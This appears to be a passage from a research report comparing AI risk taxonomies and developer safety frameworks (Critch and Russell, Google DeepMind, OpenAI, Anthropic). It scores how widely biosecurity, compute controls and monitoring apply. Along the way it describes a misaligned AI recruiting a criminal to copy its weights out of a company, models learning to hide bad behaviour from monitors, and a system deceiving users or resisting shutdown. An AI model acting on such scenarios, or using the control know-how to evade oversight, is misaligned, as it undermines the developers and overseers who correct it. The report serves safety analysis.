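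Critch and Russell use three analogies to answer the objection that AI will always serve people's interests because people build it. Colonies have grown independent of the countries that founded them and then revolted. People built the fossil fuel industry but find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. These analogies don't show that a closed economy of machines is likely, but they do counter the claim that people can always give up what they have made.

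Saeri and colleagues asked their panel who should deal with each risk, and the experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports a different objection, that somebody usually is accountable. But someone can have a duty to deal with a risk without having created it. A regulator, for example, could have a duty to prevent the production web even though no single company had built it.

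*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) supports the worry about diffusion. It warns that with autonomous AI agents, responsibility may spread so thinly that it becomes ineffective, and suggests ways to hold the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. The tree has no branch for an accountable AI, so if courts accepted that an AI can be accountable, the tree's first question would need rewriting.

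### Remedies for each type

For diffuse risks, Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates food. Small amounts of lead are imperceptible in a single meal but can damage a population's mental health over time, so the agency tests products and requires shops to keep records. Critch and Russell suggest that a company's heavy use of computing power could trigger oversight, and the company would then have to report how it uses computing and communications resources. Because individually harmless companies can do harm together, the paper also calls for one or more institutions to monitor how their algorithms interact worldwide. They would assess whether people could still shut down or redirect what the paper calls "the algorithmic economy". The paper leaves open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or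 a professional body should see the results.

To guard against impacts that are bigger than expected, they recommend professional standards and AI systems that limit their own influence. A system could predict the effects of an action before taking it, or a trusted outside source could measure its impact and send it the result. It should also behave more cautiously when many copies are running, so each copy needs at least a rough idea of how many others exist. A chatbot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would produce a terrible crowd.

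The remedies for products that turn out worse than expected come from alignment research. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but the system is unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what the person does. Deceiving the person is a poor strategy because it would spoil the information the system learns from. Problems remain if designers set up the game wrongly or if the technology changes what people want. Protecting a whole society is also harder than serving one user, because creators, users and everyone else want different things.

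Good methods don't help much if companies can ignore them, so the remedies for willful indifference are industry standards, professional codes, laws and continual examination of how companies affect people. Audits also require systems that people can understand. The X-corp auditors failed because no rule required the company's system to be understandable, and opponents of the audit argued that no technology could make it so.

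For criminal weaponization, the paper's example is an image-description program that strangers could use to target people. A developer could add a second program that checks each image and refuses the unacceptable ones. A hacker might separate the two and run the description program alone, so the developer would first obfuscate the combined code, scrambling it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to take apart. Critch and Russell thought the most rigorous obfuscation methods were promising but still too inefficient for practical use.

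They add that tools against criminals could also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. More capable states require other measures, such as computer scientists refusing to design lethal autonomous weapons. Computer scientists might also reduce the incentives for war by building AI that helps countries negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems.

As a starting point, the paper proposes a game in which Alice knows the goal of a video game, Bob has the controller, and an AI mediator suggests messages for Alice to send him. Alice can send these without penalty or write her own and incur one. The team's score is Bob's score minus any penalties. A good mediator would convey what Bob needs to know while taking up little of Alice's attention. The paper calls the larger hope of preventing wars through AI mediation a long shot.

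### Where the three measures appear

Biosecurity is *absent* from all six types, because none of the six sets of remedies includes it and the paper describes no attack with biological weapons made using AI. A reader could easily add it under types 5 and 6, since both criminals and states might use AI to make such weapons. The phrase "lab leak" appears under type 2 in the decision tree, but it refers to AI technology getting out of a laboratory, not a pathogen.

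That zero comes more from the choice of examples than from how the tree divides risks. If Critch and Russell had included one biological attack under each of types 5 and 6, biosecurity's wider breadth would have been 33%.

Compute controls count as *named* under type 1 because of the proposed reports on computing use. Critch and Russell illustrate these with thresholds from Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that April, he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report the development or distribution of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ bit operations for a training run, and 100 billion parameters for a model.

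Matheny, however, listed the reporting rule among ways to keep advanced AI from "bad actors", along with export controls on leading chips and customer checks by cloud companies. He also wanted to license harmless uses of chips that could be throttled remotely. In a RAND video about the testimony, he said that what kept him up at night was AI being used to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons that have no reliable defences.

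If the rule were classified by his purpose, it would belong under criminal weaponization, and arguably under state weaponization too, because his testimony also discusses military AI in China and Russia. Critch and Russell instead use it against a danger that requires no bad actors. If they had recommended the same rule for all three types, compute controls would have scored 50% instead of 17%.

The paper explicitly recommends continuous monitoring under types 1 and 4. For type 1, it proposes an institution that would continuously watch the worldwide behaviour of algorithms. For type 4, it says companies that deploy interactive algorithms must be "continually examined for their impact upon people and society".

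In the email story, people take years to notice that the assistant is making them distrustful. The assistant's creators wish they had asked users how they felt about their email instead of measuring only how much they used the product. Continuing surveys could have revealed the problem earlier, but the paper's analysis of type 3 does not recommend them, so monitoring is coded as *implied* for that type rather than *named*.

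The rating for Type 2 is less certain. An outside source that keeps measuring a system's impact and a supervisor who counts its copies both have to observe the system. But both proposals give this information to the AI system so that it can restrain itself, not to alert anybody to harm. In the chatbot story, the habit spreads from trial users to more than half of young adults, and surveys of those users might have caught it. Reading their conversations would have been harder, because people could download the bot and use it offline. *Implied* seems fair, although a generous reader could choose *named* and a strict one *absent*.

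The image checker under type 5 resembles the classifiers that Shah and colleagues use to detect misuse, but it only refuses requests and alerts no one. It is therefore a safeguard built into a product, and monitoring is absent under type 5. A reader who counted it as monitoring would have to consider type 6 too, since the paper says such tools could also hinder weaker states.

Regulation is a clear recommendation under types 1 and 4, which gives it the same breadth as monitoring. Including professional standards, which appear under type 2, raises that breadth to 50%. Interpretable systems reach only 17%, though counting the production web's unreadable records would raise their wider breadth to 33%. Standards and interpretability suit a scheme about accountability because standards give people duties and interpretable systems make it possible to check whether they have met them.

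### No category for rogue AI

Harm from a misaligned AI system can appear in at least four places in the tree. It belongs under type 2 if the system's creators expected the system to do very little, type 3 if they expected great benefits, and type 4 if they knew the danger and released it anyway. The production web also involves misalignment, because its companies pursue objectives that conflict with people's long-term survival, but it falls under type 1 because so many people helped create those companies.

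Critch and Russell made this choice deliberately. They point out that most technical research on large-scale AI risk had focused on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to cover interactions between many systems and the misuse of well-aligned ones. They still discuss the usual worries, explaining under type 3 that a system trained on user feedback might deceive its users, create problems that make them rely on it, or try to stop them from turning it off.

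Under this arrangement, compute controls lose the point they earned under rogue AIs in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. An off-switch for a misaligned system might help in any of the four types, but the paper does not propose one. Biosecurity no longer gets credit for the case of a rogue AI that threatens people with a bioweapon. Monitoring an AI system for deception gets no separate point either, although it would score under any heading for AI systems that people fail to control. Assistance games, the paper's main proposal for aligning a single system, score one out of six.

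The missing category has also affected how other researchers classify the paper. Slattery and colleagues matched it to four of their 24 kinds of risk: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not match it to AI that pursues its own goals, although they matched the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues to that risk. They also did not match it to multi-agent risks, which they found in only 7% of frameworks, even though the production web consists of many interacting automated companies. Anyone searching their tables for either risk would miss the production web, one of the better-known stories about both.

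### Later taxonomies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people might lose influence step by step, identifies only one risk from the accountability-based taxonomy, the production web, as matching its own thesis. It also quotes the remark that preventing such scenarios requires "effective regulatory foresight and coordination". *The AI Risk Spectrum* also divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but it allows an AI system to be the responsible party. A measure against misalignment can therefore earn a third of the total score.

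Critch later added AI to the list of possible culprits in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. Its tree first splits these events by whether anyone intended to kill. Intentional killings fall into four categories, depending on whether the intention was held by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. The fifth category covers deaths that nobody intended.

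Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions includes a biological attack, which the 2023 paper lacked. A robotics company at war with its government secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff, then sends out drones to spread the disease. Protective equipment could interrupt that attack, so biosecurity would have a wider breadth of at least 20% under the same rules. Every measure, including biosecurity, would still have a breadth of zero, because Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out solutions. They think most solutions involve political decisions about security, liberty and who should hold the power to prevent such events.

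They do say that each kind of event "warrants different preventive measures", which would count against looking for robust ones, but they give no argument for this. The claim is plausible for negotiations between states, which would do little to stop a lone killer. It is less plausible for respirators, which work no matter who sent the drones.

### The scores

Monitoring has the widest reach in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, as it did when Hendrycks and colleagues sorted risks by cause, but it leads compute controls by only one recommendation. An asterisk marks codes that involve reports on computing use. Monitoring would keep its code under type 1 without those reports, because the proposed institutions would also watch how algorithms behave. The codes for compute controls depend entirely on the reports, so a reader who counted the reports only as monitoring would give compute controls zero,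 the same as biosecurity.

| Measure | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 | Breadth | Wider breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0% | 0% |
| Compute controls | Named* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 17% | 17% |
| Monitoring | Named* | Implied | Implied | Named | Absent | Absent | 33% | 67% |
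| Removing biological knowledge (reported separately) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0% | not scored |

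## What looks robust in AI developers' own frameworks?

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Critch and Russell, address governments as well as companies. The companies that build the most capable AI systems use taxonomies more narrowly, to decide what to test for, which safeguards to build and when to hold a model back, so they tend to divide risks by what a developer could do about them.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

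Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by the measures that could address them. They therefore avoid categories named after a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, and distinguish risks mainly by which party, if any, has bad intent.

| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
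| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving wrong answers that hold up when people check them | The AI system is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

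"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here. It covers models that, through training, picked up a harmful bias or came to believe that a harmful action is good.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They mention four measures in passing: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, adding shields that verify whether an action is safe, and deploying systems in stages.

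Their reason for leaving out structural risks has more to do with their position as developers. They call these risks a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution, and say developers would struggle to address them because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. This is a sensible way for a developer to divide its work, but readers can infer little from it about where the danger lies. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a continuing AI race, which would be a structural risk in this scheme, was the most likely route to an existential catastrophe.

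Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks anyway. For instance, if developers could align a model with any target they chose, governments could require models to follow loosely worded rules.

### Measures against misuse and misalignment

To address misuse, a developer starts with threat models and uses them to identify which capabilities would be dangerous. It then tests its AI model for those capabilities and adds safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. The developer can prepare these safeguards in advance by forecasting when a model will reach the threshold.

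Some of these safeguards change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests. Others are outside the model, such as monitoring, access restrictions and security against theft. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. It has advantages, such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the far greater effort a real attacker might put in. The results contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

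Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. This depends on good oversight, and Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI's help to supervise systems more capable than they are. The second assumes that training has failed, so the developer monitors the system and limits what it can access. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's findings to train the model, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour.

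Monitoring and access restrictions therefore serve both areas, which is surprising in a scheme that separates risks by the measures they need. If the separation were perfect, every measure would belong to exactly one area and score 25%. A measure that belongs to two areas is either unusually useful or really two different measures with the same name.

Monitoring includes both watching users to prevent misuse and watching the AI system itself to catch misalignment. A classifier that recognises questions about pathogens would not necessarily detect an AI agent secretly inserting a flaw into a company's code. Access restrictions also involve two separate tasks, deciding which people may use a model and deciding which files and tools the model may use. If counted separately, monitoring of users and monitoring of AI systems would each score 25%.

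But there are also reasons to keep them together. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. A developer could detect that plot by monitoring either the system or the criminal. The two kinds of monitoring can also share equipment and staff.

### Preparing society

In the DeepMind strategy, the measure closest to biosecurity is societal readiness, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences so that attackers who gain a dangerous capability still can't cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of rapidly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.

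Biosecurity is coded *absent* for this paper. The codes come from its extended abstract, which sets out the whole strategy, and neither the measure nor the example of misuse there concerns biology. Societal readiness also involves AI systems doing the strengthening, which describes AI-assisted vaccine design better than stockpiled masks. A generous reader might still count respirators and wastewater testing, because they would do the same job against a pathogen, and that reading would give the paper 25% across the four areas.

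Monitoring is *named* for misuse and misalignment. None of the four measures suggested for mistakes is clearly monitoring. A shield, for example, blocks an unsafe action but does not necessarily alert anyone. Monitoring is *implied* in the power-grid example, because someone watching the agent might see the load rise before the line burns out. This code is weak because the watcher would need to know that the line was due for maintenance, which the agent did not know.

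Monitoring is *absent* for structural risks, largely by definition. The category includes only harms that changing one system's safety controls would not have prevented, and a developer's monitor is one of those controls. Compute controls are absent from all four areas.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Google DeepMind carries out its strategy against misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that links tests for dangerous capabilities to security and deployment safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have broadly similar policies.

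OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger must meet five conditions to become one of its "tracked categories". There must be a plausible path to the harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and a threat model that involves harm on that scale. The harm must also be impossible without frontier AI, at least at the same scale or cost, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these conditions in the April 2025 version. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development.

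Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, which are one of OpenAI's three categories. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Policy and domain | What triggers safeguards | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Security; safeguards against misuse. At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and contributions to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
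| OpenAI: cybersecurity | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Security; safeguards against misuse and misalignment; contributions to cyberdefence. The same halt at Critical |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | High: the model is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: it fully automates AI research | Security. The same halt at Critical |
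| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Classifiers; access controls; continual assessment of attempts to bypass safeguards; security |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The model replaces scarce specialists that a well-funded team would need | The same protections for more uses; policy recommendations on early detection and response |
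| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems with extensive access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Published risk reports that cover monitoring; for the industry, limits on access, code review and internal monitoring |
| Anthropic: automated research and development | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons linked to automation | Logs of all critical development work, which AI analyses for problems; tests of alignment; security research; stronger red-teaming |

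OpenAI uses some of the same safeguards against different risks. It requires security controls in all three categories, and its misuse safeguards apply to both biology and cybersecurity. Those misuse safeguards can include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to trusted users. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most releases need few new ones. This is a good practical argument for robust measures, because a company that has already paid for a monitoring system can use it against the next danger for less money.

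In OpenAI's policy, monitoring is *named* for biology and cybersecurity but only *implied* for self-improvement, where OpenAI lists only security controls and the halt. Those controls include continuous checks of event logs, but the checks are mainly meant to detect intruders and other security incidents, which this report doesn't count as monitoring. Monitoring is implied because OpenAI worries that rapid progress could outpace its ability to spot new risks and keep control of the system, and watching the system would address that. A generous reader could choose *named*, because elsewhere OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any category, and those safeguards can include a second AI that watches the first.

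Anthropic includes monitoring under all four thresholds. For weapons, it recommends quickly detecting and acting on violations of usage rules. For misalignment, it recommends monitoring how AI behaves inside the company. For automated research, it aims for "eyes on everything", which means watching employees as well as AI systems. Its recommendations for the industry would extend the controls to a company's chief executive.

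Biosecurity does better than it did in the DeepMind paper. It counts as *named* for biology because OpenAI commits to pandemic preparedness, although only to "contribute" and only at the Critical level. It also counts as *named* for new weapons because Anthropic promises to write recommendations on early detection and response, although Anthropic would be advising policymakers, not running a detection programme. For known types of weapon, biosecurity is *implied*, because Anthropic's threshold includes obtaining and deploying the weapon. Screening could stop someone from obtaining it, and protective equipment could reduce the harm if it were deployed.

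Anthropic counts known and novel weapons separately, while OpenAI treats two levels of biological danger as one category. If Anthropic's two rows were combined, biosecurity's share in its policy would rise from 25% to 33%, the same as in OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's revisions since August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

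OpenAI changed its practice before changing the document. It required a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check all the text a model processes and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin put the additional computing at roughly 20%. That is a lot for one safeguard, even if it covers many dangers.

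According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI based its new safeguards on the principles of monitoring, alignment and security. None of these is specific to one domain. If OpenAI organised its next framework around them, monitoring would itself be a heading, and it would make no sense to count the headings it helps under.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and still cited the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and mentioned work on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI did not appear to have published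 a replacement by 1 December, so the scores here use the April 2025 version.

Later announcements suggest that monitoring will be at least as prominent in a new version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented monitoring alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). OpenAI then proposed that AI companies adopt shared capability thresholds. The first test would be whether a developer can track its systems' behaviour well enough, according to РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Such a rule would make monitoring a condition for continuing development, whatever the danger.

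OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, contains another list of risks, with tiers for cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI (2026) explained that this document shows how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company was therefore using three categories for its own decisions and four for its legal duties.

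### How biosecurity becomes a set of model safeguards

Both company policies treat biology mainly as a source of dangerous knowledge that a model might provide, so their safeguards apply mostly to the model. OpenAI's own tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A refusal or a classifier can interfere when someone asks a model for help with any of these stages. Companies that sell DNA can also interfere at acquisition, and respirators and clean air can help protect the public at release. OpenAI's requirements for a High-level model include safeguards on the model, but not measures by DNA sellers or respirators and clean air for the public.

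The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse covers both kinds of defence, which makes the imbalance easy to see. Four of its five groups contain 15 safeguards that act on a model, its conversations or its users. Developers can filter dangerous biology out of training data, train models to refuse, look for suspicious patterns of use, or verify customers' identities. More unusual proposals include teaching a model false instructions for making weapons and secretly slowing its answers to a suspicious user.

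The fifth group covers the wider "ecosystem". It includes screening DNA synthesis, vetting staff in high-security laboratories, overseeing automated laboratories that take orders online, and controlling exports of dangerous biological goods. AI developers would only support the people who carry out these biosecurity measures. For screening, developers could share intelligence about how criminals use AI and help build better tools for checking sequences and customers. The Frontier Model Forum chose which societal measures to discuss partly by whether developers might help strengthen them.

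Under the definition used here, 15 of these 20 safeguards are not biosecurity, so calling all 20 "biosecurity" would overstate how much of it AI developers are doing.

The taxonomy also shows a gap in monitoring. Developers commonly monitor large language models, but the Frontier Model Forum describes detection and intervention for specialised biological tools as only theoretical so far. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a dangerous output from such a tool. The scores don't reflect this gap because monitoring gets full credit for a biology category even if it works on only one of the two kinds of AI that could help someone make a weapon.

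OpenAI's fifth condition for tracking a danger creates another problem for biosecurity. A danger can meet this condition if society has no feasible remedy for it, and OpenAI notes in the Critical row for biology that there are "few available societal safeguards". If governments bought enough respirators and built good surveillance, the case for tracking biology would weaken, and biosecurity's own success could remove the only category in which it scores.

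### Does a lack of control explain the scores?

Developers list what they control, which mostly explains these scores. They can monitor their own models for any danger, but DNA companies screen orders, health agencies look for pathogens, and governments decide who may buy chips. But some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include defences outside their own systems when the danger is a cyberattack. OpenAI asks for contributions to cyberdefence at the High threshold, but mentions pandemic preparedness only at Critical. Shah and colleagues also took their example of societal readiness from cybersecurity. Neither company controls the software in power stations or the factories that make masks. Cyberattacks may be treated differently because an AI model can find and fix flaws in software, so the company's own product is part of the defence.

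Anthropic's policy offers a better test, because its recommendations for the whole industry are not limited to what Anthropic could do alone. If developers left out biosecurity and compute controls only because they could not implement them alone, both should appear in these recommendations, but neither does. The recommendations ask each frontier developer to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, and suggest monitoring, restrictions and security as ways to support that argument. The only promise related to biosecurity is in Anthropic's plan for itself.

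Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide whether these arguments are good enough. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. But those third parties would supervise developers, not stockpile equipment or restrict chips. So the measures a document recommends seem to depend on who the recommendations are for, as well as on what one company can control. A document about the duties of AI developers will favour measures that developers carry out, even when it covers every developer.

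Compute controls are also less remote from developers than the explanation suggests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job that uses a model gets an identity number, which the software running the model checks before producing output. If a monitor finds a problem, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests.

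This resembles a shut-off power over computing, although it works through software and covers only OpenAI's research. Any developer with its own data centres could build something similar. Such a system could not stop a competitor, a thief or a foreign government from running a dangerous model elsewhere, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted compute controls to do. The halt in OpenAI's policy also applies only to OpenAI's own work on a model. It places no restriction on chips, so compute controls remain *absent* from all three of the policy's categories.

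The claim about monitoring is the most robust. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask, what the model answers and what actions it takes. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model where the developer can't see it, so monitoring covers much less of its use in every risk category.

A company is poorly placed to monitor itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has made agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord. Outside monitoring depends on access that the developer grants, and neither the OpenAI score nor the Anthropic score relies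 on such monitoring.

### Should developers list only what they can do?

Developers can reasonably answer the complaint that their frameworks neglect biosecurity. A company policy exists to guide the company's own decisions, such as whether to release a model, and a safety team can't order a city to test its wastewater. Employees and outsiders can also check whether a company installed a classifier, but would struggle to hold it to a promise about the world's supply of respirators.

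Giving a developer credit for other people's defences is also risky. The developer might argue that its model needs weaker safeguards because DNA synthesis companies will stop any attacker. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the law does not currently require these companies to screen orders, and that some don't. If a developer assumes that outside defences will fail, it will build better ones of its own.

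But developers can also leave out whole categories of risk because their control over them is limited. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework, partly because it believes that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI also said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society must respond to persuasion but argued that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". That seems right as an objection to the first reason, because a company can measure how persuasive its models are even if it can't solve the problem alone, and its measurements would help whoever has to solve it.

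Removing a category also changes the scores of measures unrelated to it. If OpenAI restored persuasion as a fourth category and recommended no biosecurity there, biosecurity's breadth would fall from 33% to 25%. Shah and colleagues' decision to set aside two areas has a larger effect. It doubles monitoring's breadth, even though monitoring doesn't help against any additional risks.

What a company "can" do also depends on what it is willing to give up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it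 has a significant lead in highly capable AI. A pause was as technically possible in 2026 as in 2023, but Anthropic had become less willing to accept the consequences of pausing alone.

A developer could compromise by adapting Anthropic's two-column format, with firm commitments about its own models in one column and what it wants governments, DNA companies and health agencies to do in the other. Anthropic's second column covers only what frontier developers, itself included, should do, but the format could cover other actors too. If Anthropic added DNA synthesis screening and limits on chips, readers could see both what the company is responsible for and what else is needed under its threat models.

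Without such a list, a high score in a developer's framework mostly shows that a measure is useful to developers. That helps a company choose which safeguards to build first, but it should carry much less weight with a government or a charity, which can pay for respirators but can't install a classifier in OpenAI's systems.

### The scores

The row for company policies combines seven categories, three from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Each cell gives breadth, then wider breadth. Figures in brackets count only the two areas that Shah and colleagues address. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no separate score.

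| Framework | Biosecurity | Compute controls | Monitoring | Removing biological knowledge (reported separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind paper | 0% / 0% (0% / 0%) | 0% / 0% (0% / 0%) | 50% / 75% (100% / 100%) | 25% (50%) |
| Company policies | 29% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 86% / 100% | 14% |

In the DeepMind row, the score for removing biological knowledge is based on a general proposal to remove dangerous capabilities. The score in the company row is based on OpenAI, which lists filtering training data and "unlearning" among its possible safeguards.

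Monitoring leads by more than one category in the company policies, and changing any single disputed code would not remove its lead. Biosecurity's second place is much less secure. If a reader judged contributing to pandemic preparedness and writing policy recommendations too vague to count, biosecurity's breadth would fall from 29% to zero, level with compute controls. Its wider breadth would stay at 43%, because both companies describe people obtaining and using biological weapons.

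## What looks robust when risks are traced step by step to the harm?

Most measures in developers' frameworks act on the developers' own models. A taxonomy that traces a risk through to its victims could correct this narrow focus, because many of the later steps happen where no developer is present, such as in a DNA supplier's warehouse or on a crowded train. How much it corrects the focus depends on where its pathways begin and end.

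### How an AI system becomes dangerous

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), an early scheme of this kind, traces how an AI system becomes dangerous but stops before anyone gets hurt. It sorts the pathways into eight categories, using four causes that can each occur before or after deployment. The causes are that someone made the system dangerous on purpose, someone made a mistake, something in the environment changed the system, or the system changed itself.

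Yampolskiy's deliberate causes after deployment include a hacker who flips a sign in a medical system so that it tries to maximise cancer cases, and an activist who helps an unsafe system escape from a laboratory because he thinks all intelligent beings should be free. A cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a system's friendliness is an environmental cause. Yampolskiy worries most about systems that people design to be malevolent, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of flaw.

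He refers readers to an earlier survey for solutions, so under the scoring rules every measure has a breadth of zero. Biosecurity's wider breadth is also zero, because none of the cells describes a biological attack. Compute controls score slightly higher because one cell includes a question-answering system that tries to get more computing power by any means, and limits on access to data centres could interrupt that.

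Biosecurity's zero follows from the grid's scope. Yampolskiy uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication and not from the "actuators" it can use at first. A pathogen is a means of doing harm, so pathogens and defences against them fall outside that scope.

### Six risks and their pathways

Ze Shen Chin, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI Standards Lab, begins roughly where Yampolskiy stops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each of six risks as a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence. It then works through an example scenario and comments on where measures could go. Upstream measures act near the source of the risk, often an AI model, and downstream measures act nearer the harm.

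| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where measures go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | Upstream on the model; downstream against a pandemic |
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out attacks | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains; conflict | Upstream on the model; downstream on cyberdefence and limiting damage |
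| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Mainly upstream, by halting development |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy | Mainly downstream, in society and the economy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Upstream on efficiency; downstream on clean energy and carbon removal |
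| Geopolitical risk | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War | On relations between countries |

Chin chose the first three because leading developers usually test for the capabilities behind them. The other three have different combinations of characteristics, and more people now consider them credible. He doesn't claim the list is complete or that each scenario represents the many ways its risk could unfold.

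In the biological pathway, a developer builds and deploys a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Chin presents AI as making existing steps easier, because he had found no credible claim that AI models were suggesting new routes to a bioweapon. He compares the pathway to the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The perpetrator needed sophisticated equipment and the skill to grow, purify and dry the spores, and AI might reduce the skill an attacker needs.

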